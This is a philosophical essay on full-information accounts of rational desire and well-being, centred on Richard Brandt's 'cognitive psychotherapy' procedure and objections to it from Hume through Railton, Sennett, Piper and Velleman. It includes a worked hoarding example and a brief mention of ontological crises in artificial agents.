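# Testing desires against the facts: Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy and full-information accounts

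## What it means to test a desire against the facts

In moral philosophy, a full-information account is any view on which what is good or rational for a person depends on what that person would want if fully informed. Such accounts address an old problem for the view that a person's good lies in getting what she wants. People want many things out of ignorance, and getting them can do harm. Suppose a thirsty woman wants to drink from a glass that she believes holds water but that actually holds bleach. Drinking it would be bad for her. On a full-information account, her good depends instead on what she would want if she knew what the glass contained. In 1979, the American philosopher Richard Brandt turned this idea into a procedure he called "cognitive psychotherapy", and several other philosophers and economists have given related accounts.

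### Instrumental and intrinsic desires

The bleach case is easy because the woman's desire to drink from the glass is an instrumental desire, a desire for something as a means to something else. She wants to quench her thirst, and the glass looked like a way to do it. Once she learns about the bleach, she no longer wants to drink from the glass, though she is still thirsty. Many of the examples in the literature involve instrumental desires. Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, describes Jones, who wants to go to Chicago only because his friend Brown lives there, but Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a skier who wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of a trip. She cancels the trip, and when the snow falls anyway, it does her no good.

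An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, one that would remain if the person set aside all thought of the thing's consequences. It is much less obvious how a fact could correct such a desire. Regan gives the example of an adult whose desire for artistic achievement came from childhood misperceptions about how to please her parents. She no longer paints to please anyone, so her desire does not depend on those misperceptions in the way that Jones's wish to go to Chicago depends on a belief about Brown.

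Some cases fall awkwardly between the two. Heathwood imagines someone who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe cherry allergy. The craving is intrinsic, and most people would lose it, or at least refuse the pie, on learning of the allergy. But Heathwood points out that eating the pie might still be good in itself for the eater. The harm comes from the other desires that the sickness will frustrate. On that reading, the allergy is a reason to refuse the pie that outweighs the craving, but an informed person's refusal does not by itself show that wanting the pie was a mistake.

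The classic reason to doubt that facts can correct an intrinsic desire comes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argued that a passion, which for him includes desires as well as emotions, does not represent anything, so unlike a belief it cannot misrepresent the world. Being angry, like being thirsty or more than five foot high, is a state a person is in, and it cannot conflict with the truth because it is not a copy of anything. He allowed that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on the false supposition that something exists, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not achieve their end. Otherwise the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn it", so in his view a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason. Even in those two cases, Hume added, the fault strictly lies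 in the judgment and not in the passion.

One of Hume's own examples leaves a little more room than this for facts to correct a desire. A man wants a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and he stops wanting it when someone convinces him that he is mistaken. His mistake is about the fruit itself, not about what it leads to. A strict Humean can reply that he wanted a pleasant taste all along and the fruit was only a way of getting one. That may be right about fruit, but it is less convincing about a career or a marriage, where people seem to want the thing itself under a false impression of it. Full-information accounts have something to offer in such cases. Hume also thought that our passions yield "without any opposition" as soon as we see the mistake, a psychological claim that later writers had good reason to question.

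### From Sidgwick to Railton

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, wrote what Heathwood thinks may be the first thorough discussion of the idea that a person's good consists in what he desires. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick started from Hobbes's statement that a man calls good whatever he desires, and narrowed it to what a man desires for itself and for himself. An obvious objection is that a man may drink champagne even though he knows it will disagree with him. The bad effects, Sidgwick wrote, "though fore-seen are not fore-felt", so they do not counteract the present desire as strongly as they should. The thing desired can also disappoint when it comes, even if the person predicted its consequences correctly. Sidgwick therefore proposed that a person's good is what he would desire, if he thought he could attain it, given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual",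 of what having it would be like.

That formula deals with one object at a time. To define a person's good on the whole, Sidgwick had to compare entire courses of conduct. He defined a man's future good on the whole as what the man would desire *now* if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. Sidgwick did not treat a lack of later regret as proof that a man had chosen well, because some conduct changes what people want, and a man who has settled into the life of a "contented pig" may feel no regret.

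Sidgwick observed that this definition contains only facts, actual or hypothetical, and no judgment of value or "dictate of Reason". He accepted it as an intelligible reading of "good". But he thought it closer to common sense to treat the desire for one's good as authoritative, so he preferred to define that good as what one would desire if one's desires were in harmony with reason.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, took over the formula without that reservation and applied it to whole plans of life. He began with some principles of rational choice. A person should use effective means to her ends, should prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan does and more, and should prefer the plan with the better chance of success. These principles eliminate some plans and typically leave a group of others, none of them better than the rest. The rational plan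 is the one she would choose from that group with "deliberative rationality", that is, if she knew the relevant facts, made no errors of reasoning, and had considered what it would be like to carry out each plan. That plan "determines his real good". Someone who does the best she can with limited information follows a plan that is only subjectively rational. Rawls did not blame such a person if things go badly, but in that case her apparent good differs from her real good.

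Rawls, then, judges a single desire by its place in a plan. A mathematician who wants to prove that π is an algebraic number will drop the aim on learning that it is impossible. Other desires that depend on false beliefs are irrational only to the degree that the false belief makes the plan unworkable or keeps the person from adopting a better one. Rawls also discussed desires with a dubious history, such as aversions that grew out of accidental associations in childhood, and credited Brandt for the point. But he allowed that these may fit well into a rational plan, in which case they "turn out to be perfectly rational after all". Regan's artist could presumably keep her ambition on those terms.

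The economist John Harsanyi came to the test through utilitarianism. He held that we should satisfy people's preferences, but thought it absurd that we should have the same obligation to satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. So he distinguished a person's manifest preferences from his true preferences. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may reflect factual errors, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if he knew every relevant fact, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind most favourable to rational choice. Harsanyi believed that this distinction respected what he called preference autonomy, the principle that the ultimate criterion of what is good for an individual can only be his own wants and preferences.

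Regan, replying to Harsanyi in 1985, asked which preferences he meant to correct. If he meant only cases like Jones and Chicago, the theory was much less ambitious than it looked. If he also meant ultimate preferences, he needed to explain why the hypothetical ones should count for more than the real ones. Harsanyi partly clarified which he meant in a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. His first example there is again an instrumental preference. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, when medicine A is the one that would cure him. But Harsanyi also argued, against Hume, that factual assumptions shape what people want for its own sake. A listener may prefer one concert to another because he expects the music to be better, and he may be wrong. Harsanyi still agreed with much of Hume, holding that once all the factual assumptions are in place, psychological drives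 determine what a person wants.

The same paper describes how a means can turn into an end, which Harsanyi called transmutation. An engineering student takes up mathematics because it is useful for computations, gets better at it, and develops an intellectual interest in it. Such a change complicates any attempt to test desires, because the student might discover that engineers hardly need the mathematics and still love it.

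Most of the later debate concerns two further versions. Brandt asked whether a desire would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly confronted relevant available information at suitable times. In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want the actual person to want. One of Railton's examples is Lonnie, a sick man who wants milk when clear liquids would help him. Zhuang (2025) continues the argument over intrinsic desires in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. He notes that Lonnie's case concerns a means to health, and argues that Railton's account has difficulty with things that are intrinsically good for someone.

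### What the test is supposed to settle

Brandt wanted to know which desires are rational, while Sidgwick, Harsanyi and Railton wanted to know what is good for a person. Rawls tried to answer both questions with one account of rational plans. The answers can differ. For example, a woman who knows all the facts may rationally want to give up her career to look after her brother, even though the sacrifice is bad for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains that accounts of well-being have usually counted only some of a person's informed desires, partly to allow for such self-sacrifice, and that it has proved difficult to say which desires should count. Which desires count morally is a third question. Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy and malice from his measure of social utility even when they belong to someone's true preferences.

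A further question is which values to keep after a discovery about what the world contains. None of the formulations above addresses it directly.

Whichever question is at issue, the test can define the answer, so that something is good for a person *because* she would want it if informed, or it can give evidence about an answer that does not depend on what she would want. Sobel distinguishes in the same way between desires that ground what is good for someone and desires that merely track it. In one common example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, with whom she is incompatible. In another, a person would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. In both cases, informed desires match the person's good better than actual desires do. We would expect this on either view, so the usual examples do not show which is right.

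The philosopher David Enoch illustrates the difference with a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, we would not have that reason to check the battery. Enoch infers that improving someone's desires with information makes sense only if there is already a fact about her good for the improved desires to match. Sobel presents the analogy in order to resist this conclusion.

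Economists have used preferences in both roles. According to Heathwood, A. C. Pigou held in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and he used desires, measured in money, as an indirect guide to it. Later economists treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. The role matters when the test gives a strange result. If the test only supplies evidence, the result may mean that the procedure went wrong, and other evidence can override it. But no other evidence is available if the test defines what is good, so one must either accept the result or give up the definition.

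### When the picture of the world changes

An ontology, here, is a picture of what the world consists of. Ontology change is a change in that picture, after which the things a person or agent valued may no longer appear in it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an artificial agent that understands the world through classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent defines temperature by how atoms move. If a quantum model then replaces its classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined and may not appear at all, so the agent can't tell from its goal which states of the world to prefer. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and says that humans go through them too.

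The woman who learns that her glass does not contain water is in a simpler position, because water still exists and she can look for some. The agent first has to work out what, if anything, should replace temperature in the new picture. Hume's remark about passions that suppose the existence of unreal objects does not settle the matter, because it is unclear whether temperature has turned out to be unreal or just to be something other than the agent thought.

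### Decisions in running the test

Anyone who wants to run the test on an actual desire has several decisions to make:

- Which desire to test. The woman's wish to drink from the glass fails at once, while her wish to be rid of her thirst does not.
- Which facts to supply. Sidgwick required all the consequences of every course open to the person, whereas Brandt required only relevant information that is available.
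- How to present them. Sidgwick's champagne drinker already knew the facts, and they did not move him.
- Whose verdict to take. What an informed version of a person would want for itself may differ from what it would want for the actual person.
- How to read the result. A desire may weaken without disappearing, or survive under one reasonable way of running the test and fail under another.
- Why to heed it. As Regan objects, the only ultimate preferences a person actually has are her present ones, and it is not obvious what good it does her to satisfy preferences she would have had if she had known more.

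## Brandt's procedure, step by step

Brandt set out his procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), after sketching it about ten years earlier in the paper "Rational Desires". He started from clinical psychology, where many therapies of the time had patients attend to facts about the things they wanted or feared. Researchers thought this was an important part of why the patients' behaviour changed. Brandt also believed that nobody acts from belief alone, because a present desire always supplies the motive. So if attending to the facts changes what a patient does, it must have changed what she wants. In the reconstruction Sennett gives in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, this argument took Brandt from findings about therapy to the general claim that facts can weaken, remove or create desires. We can therefore criticise a desire by working out what the facts would do to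 it.

Brandt called the procedure cognitive psychotherapy, but he borrowed only the part of therapy in which a person confronts facts and logic. The name is misleading because the procedure is not a treatment and involves no therapist.

### The steps

Brandt describes the procedure as "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it", vividly and at a suitable time.

The person first isolates the intrinsic desire. In "Rational Desires", Brandt defined this as a desire for something that would persist if she put out of mind all thoughts about its probable consequences and any other thought about it that is not part of its concept. The second condition rules out cases like Regan's Jones, who wants to go to Chicago only because he thinks Brown lives there. Brown's living there is neither a consequence of Jones's going nor part of the concept of Chicago, so Jones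 has to set the thought aside, and without it he has no wish to go. Sennett finds Brandt unclear about why he tests only intrinsic desires, and suggests that they are the hardest cases, so a procedure that works on them should work on the rest.

Next she gathers the relevant available information. *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, defines "available" as obtainable in theory through the science of the person's own time. A smoker today must confront the evidence about lung cancer even if he has never looked it up, but a smoker in 1850 would not have had to, because nobody had that evidence yet. Brandt counted information as relevant if it would affect the desire. Adrian Piper considers this criterion circular in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*.

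Then she represents the information to herself. According to the MIT notes, she should be alert, picture the facts in plenty of detail, and have no doubt that they are true. She may need to do this many times. Brandt admitted that nobody can hold every feature of every alternative in mind at once, or give them all equal attention. He thought we should get as close as we can and accept that we fall short of ideal rationality.

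Finally she sees whether the desire has survived. Brandt counted a person's desire as rational when it "would survive or be produced by careful cognitive psychotherapy". He called it irrational if "it cannot survive compatibly with clear and repeated judgements about established facts". The word "would" means that a desire can be rational or irrational even if nobody carries out the procedure. The words "or be produced by" extend the definition to desires the person does not yet have.

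Brandt uses "rational" in a weak sense. In the earlier paper, he defined an irrational desire as one that would not survive in a given person if that person were vividly aware of what could be known, and a rational desire as simply one that is not irrational. He added that lacking a rational desire need not be irrational, so rational desires are permitted rather than required.

The result also depends on the individual. Two people could want the same thing, confront the same facts and get opposite results, because one person's desire happens to fade and the other's doesn't. Sennett objects that we don't treat beliefs this way, since we ask whether the evidence supports a belief and not just whether this particular believer would give it up.

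### What Brandt excludes

Brandt required the person to rely on reflection alone. He excluded the prestige of other people, evaluative language, external rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because each could bring someone's values into the procedure. If a gambler stops wanting to gamble because a doctor he admires calls it squalid, we learn about the doctor's values and the gambler's admiration, but little about how the facts would affect his desire. Brandt planned to use the test to say what is good, so he could not let opinions about what is good affect the result. Norman Daniels, one of his main critics, called this the empiricist constraint, meaning that justification in ethics must rest on facts and logic alone.

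The ban on relaxation is harder to understand, since being relaxed is not a value judgement. One defence is that relaxation can change a desire whatever the facts are. Someone who repeatedly relaxes while thinking about a dangerous climb may lose their fear of it even if every fact about the climb supports that fear.

Sennett objects that Brandt can't so easily separate the information in these therapies from the rest of the treatment. Some of them present facts to patients who are relaxed or under self-hypnosis, on the theory that relaxation makes people more receptive. The success of such a treatment does not show that the facts alone would have worked. Brandt also kept repetition, vividness and timing as conditions, though none of these is information. Another critic, Noah Lemos, observes that Brandt would not need these conditions if he meant only that a rational person takes account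 of the consequences of her actions.

I think Brandt has a fair answer to the charge that he chose his conditions arbitrarily. Repetition and vividness help a person take in a fact whether it supports the desire or undermines it, and Sennett grants that they seem to depend less on prior values than what Brandt left out. But this doesn't show that facts presented this way change desires without the rest of the therapy. That is a question for experiments, and later research on extinction is relevant.

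### How people learn and unlearn desires

Hume argued that a desire represents nothing, so it can't conflict with the truth. Brandt got around this by looking at how people come to have their desires. He drew on the learning theory of his day, which Piper summarises. In classical conditioning, a neutral experience repeatedly accompanies one that is pleasant or unpleasant by nature, until the person responds to the neutral experience in the same way. In what Brandt called direct conditioning, the thought of something pleasant repeatedly accompanies something unpleasant, and the person begins to shrink from the pleasant thing. Under the principle of stimulus generalization, someone who has learned to like one thing will also like similar things, and will like them more the more similar they are.

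People can also unlearn desires. In counterconditioning, an unpleasant experience replaces the pleasant one that used to accompany the desired thing. In extinction, which Brandt called inhibition, the thing keeps occurring without the experience that once reinforced the response, and the response weakens. Piper regards a third method, discrimination, as the most important for Brandt's argument. A person using it reminds herself how the thing she wants or fears differs from things that resemble it.

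One of Piper's examples shows how this is supposed to work. A child's parents disapprove whenever she plays, and she grows into an adult with an aversion to relaxation and humour. Play isn't generally punished outside her family, and no one is going to punish her for it now. Suppose she vividly reminds herself of this each time she feels the aversion. She then repeatedly thinks of play without the punishment that made it unpleasant, and if the theory is right, the aversion should weaken. The example also helps explain why Brandt cared about repetition and timing, since extinction takes many trials and each one has to happen while the response is active.

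On this account, a fact can count against an intrinsic desire even though the desire is neither true nor false. The woman's aversion to play exists because of an association, and the facts show that the association does not hold.

The learning theory is open to dispute. Noggle (1995), in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, doubts that classical conditioning implants desires, since it typically shapes involuntary responses such as salivation. He looks instead to operant conditioning, in which a reward strengthens the motivation to do something.

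Brandt himself raised a different worry, that his theory would count too many desires as irrational. Almost every learned desire depends on some association, and anyone can point out a difference between what she now wants and what first gave her pleasure. Brandt listed a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness among the desires that might turn out to be irrational. His solution was to call a desire irrational only to the extent that repeating the facts "would actually diminish it", so being able to imagine it fading is not enough.

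Piper replies that this is no distinction, because "would" already concerns imagined circumstances and so Brandt is still talking about what we can conceive. That doesn't seem to follow, since we can conceive of a stone dissolving in water even though it would not dissolve if we dropped it in. Piper has a stronger objection in asking how Brandt could know the result in advance. Brandt wanted to argue that benevolent desires are rational, so he needed to predict how they would respond to the procedure without waiting for each person to try it.

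Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, also objected to definitions that rest on what would happen in hypothetical circumstances. Shope thought a desire is irrational because certain factors have too little influence on it in the actual situation. Shope added that a desire can start badly and improve, much as a belief that began as a prejudice may later gain the support of good evidence.

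### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt described four ways in which a desire can go wrong. Piper gives examples of each.

**False belief.** Someone wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks it will satisfy his parents' wish for him to be financially secure for life. He then discovers that they care more about his happiness and do not think he needs that kind of security to be happy. This looks like an instrumental desire, which Hume's account could handle. It becomes a case for Brandt if the son has come to want the career for its own sake, as Regan's artist came to want artistic achievement.

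**Artificial arousal in cultural transmission.** People pick up some desires and aversions from advertising or the attitudes around them, without any experience of the thing. Someone may dislike the idea of a low-prestige job that he would find quite satisfying. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) discusses a viewer who comes to want a vacuum device that cuts hair after watching late-night infomercials. Heathwood argues that if the viewer is still pleased with the device after it arrives, getting it was good for him, and the desire's dubious origin is not enough to make it defective. Brandt could agree that the origin is not enough. It may lead us to expect that the desire would fade under cognitive psychotherapy, but on his definition the desire is irrational only if it actually would.

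**Generalization from untypical examples.** A woman who was once bitten by a dog now assumes that all dogs are apt to bite. Her aversion comes from one untypical dog.

**Early deprivation can exaggerate desires.** A child who felt powerless may become an adult driven to accumulate power. Neglect can similarly exaggerate the desire for recognition, and poverty the desire for wealth.

### A worked case: hoarding money

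Martin, for example, had parents who often could not pay for food. He now has a secure job and large savings, but he still hates to spend anything.

To isolate the intrinsic desire, Martin sets aside every thought of what the money could buy or protect him from. If the desire disappears, he only wanted security, and looking at his pension may be enough to correct it. If he still likes to watch the balance grow and dislikes seeing it fall, even with no use for the money in mind, that remaining desire is the one to test.

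Then he collects the facts. His savings would cover his expenses for many years, and he can estimate how likely he is to lose both the savings and his job. The desire took hold when the family might not eat if they were a few coins short. He also has to consider what he has given up by hoarding. For example, he has not visited his sister in years because of the fare.

Martin goes over all this in detail when he is alert. He pictures the kitchen he grew up in and the one he has now. He does this when he is about to refuse an expense, because the desire is active then, and he keeps it up for weeks. Nobody calls him a miser or congratulates him when he buys the train ticket, and he does no breathing exercises beforehand.

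He has to watch whether he still enjoys the growing balance, not only whether he spends more. As with Heathwood's cherry pie, a person can decide against acting on a desire that is as strong as ever. If the enjoyment disappears, the desire was irrational. If the desire shrinks to an ordinary liking for thrift, it was irrational only to the extent that it shrank, which fits the idea that deprivation *exaggerates* a desire. He may also find that he now wants to see his sister for her own sake, and that desire counts as rational because the procedure produced it.

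Martin's desire may also survive. Piper doubts that reflecting on early poverty would remove such a desire. Martin might look back at the kitchen and congratulate himself on how far he has come, which would strengthen the desire. Or it may be so embedded in his character that no amount of reflection will remove it. In either case the desire is rational by Brandt's definition, even though it arose in one of the four ways Brandt described as mistaken.

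### Replacing "good" with "rationally desired"

Brandt's larger purpose for the test was to support a reforming definition of "good", one that recommends a clearer way of talking rather than reporting what speakers already mean. We would say "rationally desired" instead of "good", and "the rational thing to do" instead of "the best thing to do". Someone who asks whether friendship is good would then be asking whether the desire for it would survive exposure to the facts, and psychology could help to answer that.

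Brandt defended the proposal by claiming that, in the uses of "good" that have mattered to philosophers, we make no "identifiable point" that we could not make by talking about rational desire instead. He also claimed that talking about rational desire lets us say things we cannot say with "good", because "good" is not flexible enough for the questions we want to raise about desires.

Sennett concentrates on the phrase "identifiable point". If it covers only what we can put in purely descriptive terms, the claim that descriptive language can express it is trivial. If it covers everything that "good" means, the claim needs an argument, and Brandt offered only two examples. R. M. Hare had argued that moral words also have a prescriptive meaning, which goes beyond description. Martin could accept that his desire to hoard would survive the procedure and still wonder whether hoarding is any good,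 which seems to be a different question.

One reply is that "rational" is not purely descriptive. According to Piper, Brandt held that when we call an action rational, we both describe and recommend it. But if the recommendation comes from the praise that "rational" already carries in ordinary speech, Brandt has let evaluative language into his definition after excluding it from his procedure. He would do better to say that people usually stop trusting a desire once they learn that it depends on a mistake, so the description is enough to guide them. That is plausible for desires that fade, but much less so for a desire that survives only because no fact affects it.

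### Desires that resist the procedure

Brandt knew that some desires would survive in this way. A person may have learned them so firmly at an early age that they "resist extinction by inhibition and anything else". He accepted that such desires are rational by his definition, and acknowledged that readers might find this surprising.

Sennett thinks this was a serious mistake. He describes a man who eats compulsively, fully aware of the danger, and an alcoholic who can't control his drinking even after losing his family, job and friends. If no fact would weaken these cravings, they are rational by Brandt's definition, though to Sennett they look like paradigm cases of irrationality. He also considers a fully psychotic adult on whom the procedure has no effect, so all her desires count as rational. Brandt could say that he was writing about people who function normally. Sennett answers that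 many of them have a similar habit or obsession and differ from the psychotic adult only in degree.

One defence of Brandt is that the alcoholic has not really appreciated the facts. Sennett calls this speculation at best and question-begging at worst, and he is right if the only evidence for it is that the man still drinks. A better defence separates the craving from the drinking. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, explains that Brandt had two standards for actions. An action is rational "to a first approximation" if the person, with her actual desires, would do it if her beliefs and awareness of the facts were as good as they could be. It is fully rational if she would still do it if all her desires were also rational. The alcoholic presumably wants his family back as well as wanting a drink. If he would refuse the drink with all the facts vividly in mind, drinking is irrational even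 though the craving is not. He would also have good reason to get rid of the craving, by medication if necessary, because it frustrates so much else that he wants.

That probably covers most real addicts. It does not cover someone who would go on drinking even with all the relevant facts in mind, and Brandt has to accept that this person's desire counts as rational. Piper's example is a person whose desire for alcoholic oblivion is unaffected by medical articles on what alcohol does to the liver. Piper distinguishes two readings of the test. On the first, a desire passes if it survives for any reason. On the second, it passes only if it survives because the person recognises that it is rational. Brandt chose the first, more permissive reading. The second would require a standard of rationality that does not depend on whether the desire survives, and he was trying to do without one.

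Noggle's work suggests why a desire might survive exposure to the facts even if it has no merit. A week after cutting himself while opening a box, Noggle started to open another and had such a strong urge not to touch the knife that he drew back his hand, although he still believed the risk was small. He had also seen children in Little League baseball keep flinching from approaching balls after they became convinced that putting up the glove was the safest response. He attributes such urges to "quasi-beliefs", states that help to produce desires as beliefs do but do not respond to evidence in the same way. If a quasi-belief helps to produce Martin's desire to hoard, that desire might survive simply because the facts do not change the quasi-belief.

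Sennett proposes a third class for cases like these: non-rational desires, on which the procedure has no effect. Irrational desires would be those it weakens, and rational desires those it creates or strengthens. The alcoholic's craving would then be non-rational. Sennett complains that Brandt gave no argument for recognising only two classes. If there is a third, a desire that is not irrational need not be rational, and there might turn out to be no rational desires at all.

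Brandt could reply that this is largely a matter of labels, since by "rational" he only meant "not irrational to have". If the question is which desires the facts count against, two classes are enough. But his reforming definition also puts "rationally desired" where we used to say "good", and for that purpose I think Sennett is right that Brandt needed something stronger than the facts not counting against a desire. Sennett's scheme has a problem too, because the facts might neither weaken nor strengthen many ordinary pleasures, such as enjoying music. These would then be non-rational along with the craving.

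Daniels, whose criticisms Sennett reports, thought the procedure was too weak because it leaves stubborn mistaken desires in place, and Brandt would not allow an expert, drugs, or rewards and punishments to remove them. Daniels suggested using stronger techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken. But we would first have to know which desires those are, and the procedure was supposed to be how we found out. Drugs might remove a well-founded desire as easily as a mistaken one. Daniels has a possible reply, because Brandt's four kinds of mistake describe how a desire came about, and we can often find that out without waiting to see whether the desire fades, as with Martin's hoarding. But a bad history is not decisive. Rawls allowed that a desire with a dubious past may fit well into a rational plan, and Shope's point about improved grounds supports him.

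Daniels also argued that Brandt could not consistently combine the empiricist constraint with a second requirement, that a moral code must appeal to desires that people actually have or would have if rational. Daniels called this the disalienation constraint, and it may explain why Brandt was so untroubled by stubborn desires. If we called Martin's desire irrational even though no fact could change it, we would be asking him to live by a standard that might not motivate him, however much he learned. Brandt's rule avoids this, but it also exempts some desires from criticism because of the strength of early training, which is neither a fact about their objects nor a piece of logic.

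According to Sennett, Lemos objected that Brandt's definitions make some desires that we naturally consider rational come out irrational, and the reverse. For Hubin, what matters is whether a desire *should* survive the facts, not whether it would, and he offers examples of desires that would fade for the wrong reasons. A man wants tripe for dinner, but the desire would not survive repeated, vivid thoughts of where tripe comes from. A woman wants to spend her life with someone, but could not go on wanting it if she knew every thought that person had ever had. Hubin sees no reason for either of them to act differently now. The desires would fade because he is squeamish or she is insecure, and the facts would cure neither trait.

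Brandt's best reply to Lemos is that a reforming definition only has to be more useful than the word it replaces, even if it doesn't match ordinary judgements about which desires are rational. He could add that the tripe eater's desire does depend on his not thinking about something true, and that it may be worth his while to know this. But Lemos also doubted that freedom from intense cravings and aversions has much to do with acting rationally, even if the procedure could provide it. That doubt is hard to dismiss, because the tripe eater can know exactly where tripe comes from, choose not to dwell on it, and enjoy his dinner without making any mistake.

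## Choosing the facts and how vividly to present them

The tripe eater loses his appetite because he repeatedly pictures where tripe comes from. Anyone who runs the test has to decide whether that fact belongs in it and whether picturing it is the right way to take it in. These decisions are separate, because a smoker can know all the figures on lung cancer without ever being moved by them, and he can be terrified by a photograph of a diseased lung without learning anything about his own chances.

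### Four standards of information

Brandt asked only for information available in the person's own time. Railton requires a self who is "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances", which includes facts nobody has discovered. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how such accounts came to demand so much. They begin with information about what the person wants and what would follow from getting it. But a person can know all about one option and nothing about a better one, so many philosophers add information about every life open to her, though Shemmer is not sure they need to. They then add the capacity to understand the information, experience of what those lives are like, and the ability to reason from ends to means.

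The British philosopher Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, started from the much weaker condition that a desire based on a false belief gives a person no reason to act on it. By itself, this condition removes errors but adds no new information. Williams went further, though, and allowed that someone can have a reason to do something because of a fact she has never heard of. In 1989 the American philosopher David Lewis asked for the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the options. A person meets that standard if she accurately imagines what each option would be like, even if she is ignorant of much else.

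These standards can give different results for the same desire. Egonsson (2006), in *Hypotetiska preferenser*, describes a listener who finds a piece of music beautiful only as long as he believes that Schubert wrote it. When he learns that a cheap computer program composed it, he no longer finds it beautiful. Suppose that Anna, who is like this listener, comes across a piano piece and wants to learn it for its own sake, with no idea who wrote it. Weeks of practice would bore her. Every catalogue attributes the piece to Schubert, and if she believed this, she would hear so much more in it that she would want to learn it despite the boredom. In fact a computer program composed it, and someone slipped it into an archive without leaving any evidence.

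| Standard | What Anna takes into account | Her desire |
|---|---|---|
| No false beliefs (Williams's condition, taken alone) | Nothing new, since she has no false belief about the piece | Survives |
| Accurate imagination (Lewis) | How dull the practice would be | Fades |
| Available information (Brandt) | The dull practice, and the evidence that Schubert wrote the piece | Survives |
| All information (Railton) | The dull practice, and the computer program | Fades |

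Brandt's standard approves a desire that depends on misleading evidence. That is a serious fault if we want to know what is good for Anna, but less of one if we want to know whether she is rational, because nobody could have given her better information. Likewise, the smoker in 1850 was not irrational for failing to consider evidence that did not exist, but smoking still harmed him. Railton was asking about a person's good, so he had reason to include undiscovered facts.

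If they are included, nobody can carry out the test or know much about how it would come out. Sobel, who defends informed-desire accounts, uses this difficulty to answer critics such as Enoch, who suspect philosophers of designing the informed self to deliver answers they already believe. Sobel replies that anyone with that aim would be unlikely to choose an informed self whose wants are so hard to discover. This is a fair answer to the critics, but it doesn't help a person who wants to test one of her own desires.

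Removing false beliefs requires the least of a person and keeps the result closest to what she already wants. But people are often ignorant without being mistaken. The man with an undiagnosed cherry allergy may never have thought about allergies, and someone who has never tasted pineapple need not be wrong about it. If we say the man has an unspoken belief that the pie is safe, then by the same reasoning Anna has an unspoken belief that a human wrote her piece. If we correct every belief of that kind, we supply most of the information that Railton wanted.

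Sobel's own rationale for informed desires also supports something like Lewis's standard. He thinks the point of giving people information is to let them understand accurately what an option would be like. For example, an expert who wants to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best could have him cleanse his palate between tastes, make sure he is equally hungry for each flavour, and vary the order so that lingering toothpaste does not always spoil the same one. She can do all this without knowing which flavour he will prefer, so this gives us a principle for choosing facts that doesn't depend on the answer we hope to get.

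It is hard to say how much "what it would be like" covers. If it covers only how an experience feels, it makes no difference who wrote Anna's piece. It also makes no difference whether someone's friend is real or an actor who plays the part perfectly for life, yet most people care a great deal about that. If it also covers what the thing really is, a person may need to know a great many facts to imagine even one option accurately.

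### Which facts are relevant

Nobody can dwell on every available fact, so Brandt limited the test to relevant ones, meaning those that would change the desire if the person dwelt on them. This definition is appealing because a psychologist could in principle identify the relevant facts without having any opinion about what is worth wanting.

Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that Brandt's account of relevance is circular. Information is relevant if it affects the desire, and it will affect the desire if it is relevant. Its content plays no part in making it relevant. Piper infers that on Brandt's view it makes no sense to criticise someone for failing to take relevant information seriously. If the information does not affect that person's choices, it is irrelevant by definition, however pertinent it looks to everyone else. On this view, medical articles that do not change a drinker's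 desire for oblivion have no bearing on whether that desire is rational.

Strictly speaking, this is not circular, because Brandt defines relevance by causal effect and does not then define causal effect by relevance. We define "soluble" in much the same way, by what would happen in water. Piper's inference also seems too quick, because for Brandt a fact's relevance depends on the effect it *would* have if the person dwelt on it vividly. A drinker who has skimmed an article about the liver has not done that. If dwelling on it would weaken his desire to drink, the article is relevant and we can criticise him for ignoring it.

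Piper extends the objection to choices between several options. On such choices, Brandt quoted the psychologist Roger Shepard's observation that people sometimes realise afterwards that their choice was not the best even by their own standards. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Brandt cannot say that such a person overlooked something relevant, because whatever did not affect the decision was irrelevant at the time. Brandt can again answer that the fact was relevant if it would have affected the decision had the person attended to it properly.

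But Piper has a stronger point about "properly", because Brandt gave no criterion for when someone has represented a fact adequately. Suppose the drinker thinks hard about his liver and still wants a drink as much as ever. Either the fact is irrelevant or he has not represented it well enough, and we can't tell which from Brandt's definition. So we can't settle which facts are relevant until we know how the person is supposed to represent them.

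### Words, images and figures

The American philosopher David Velleman argued in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988) that Brandt had no way to settle this. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Brandt's test depends on how a person would react to the facts if she represented them in an ideally vivid way.
2. To think about a fact at all, she has to represent it somehow, for example in words, in a mental image or in figures.
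3. Different representations of the same fact can move her differently.
4. None of them is *the* ideally vivid representation of that fact.
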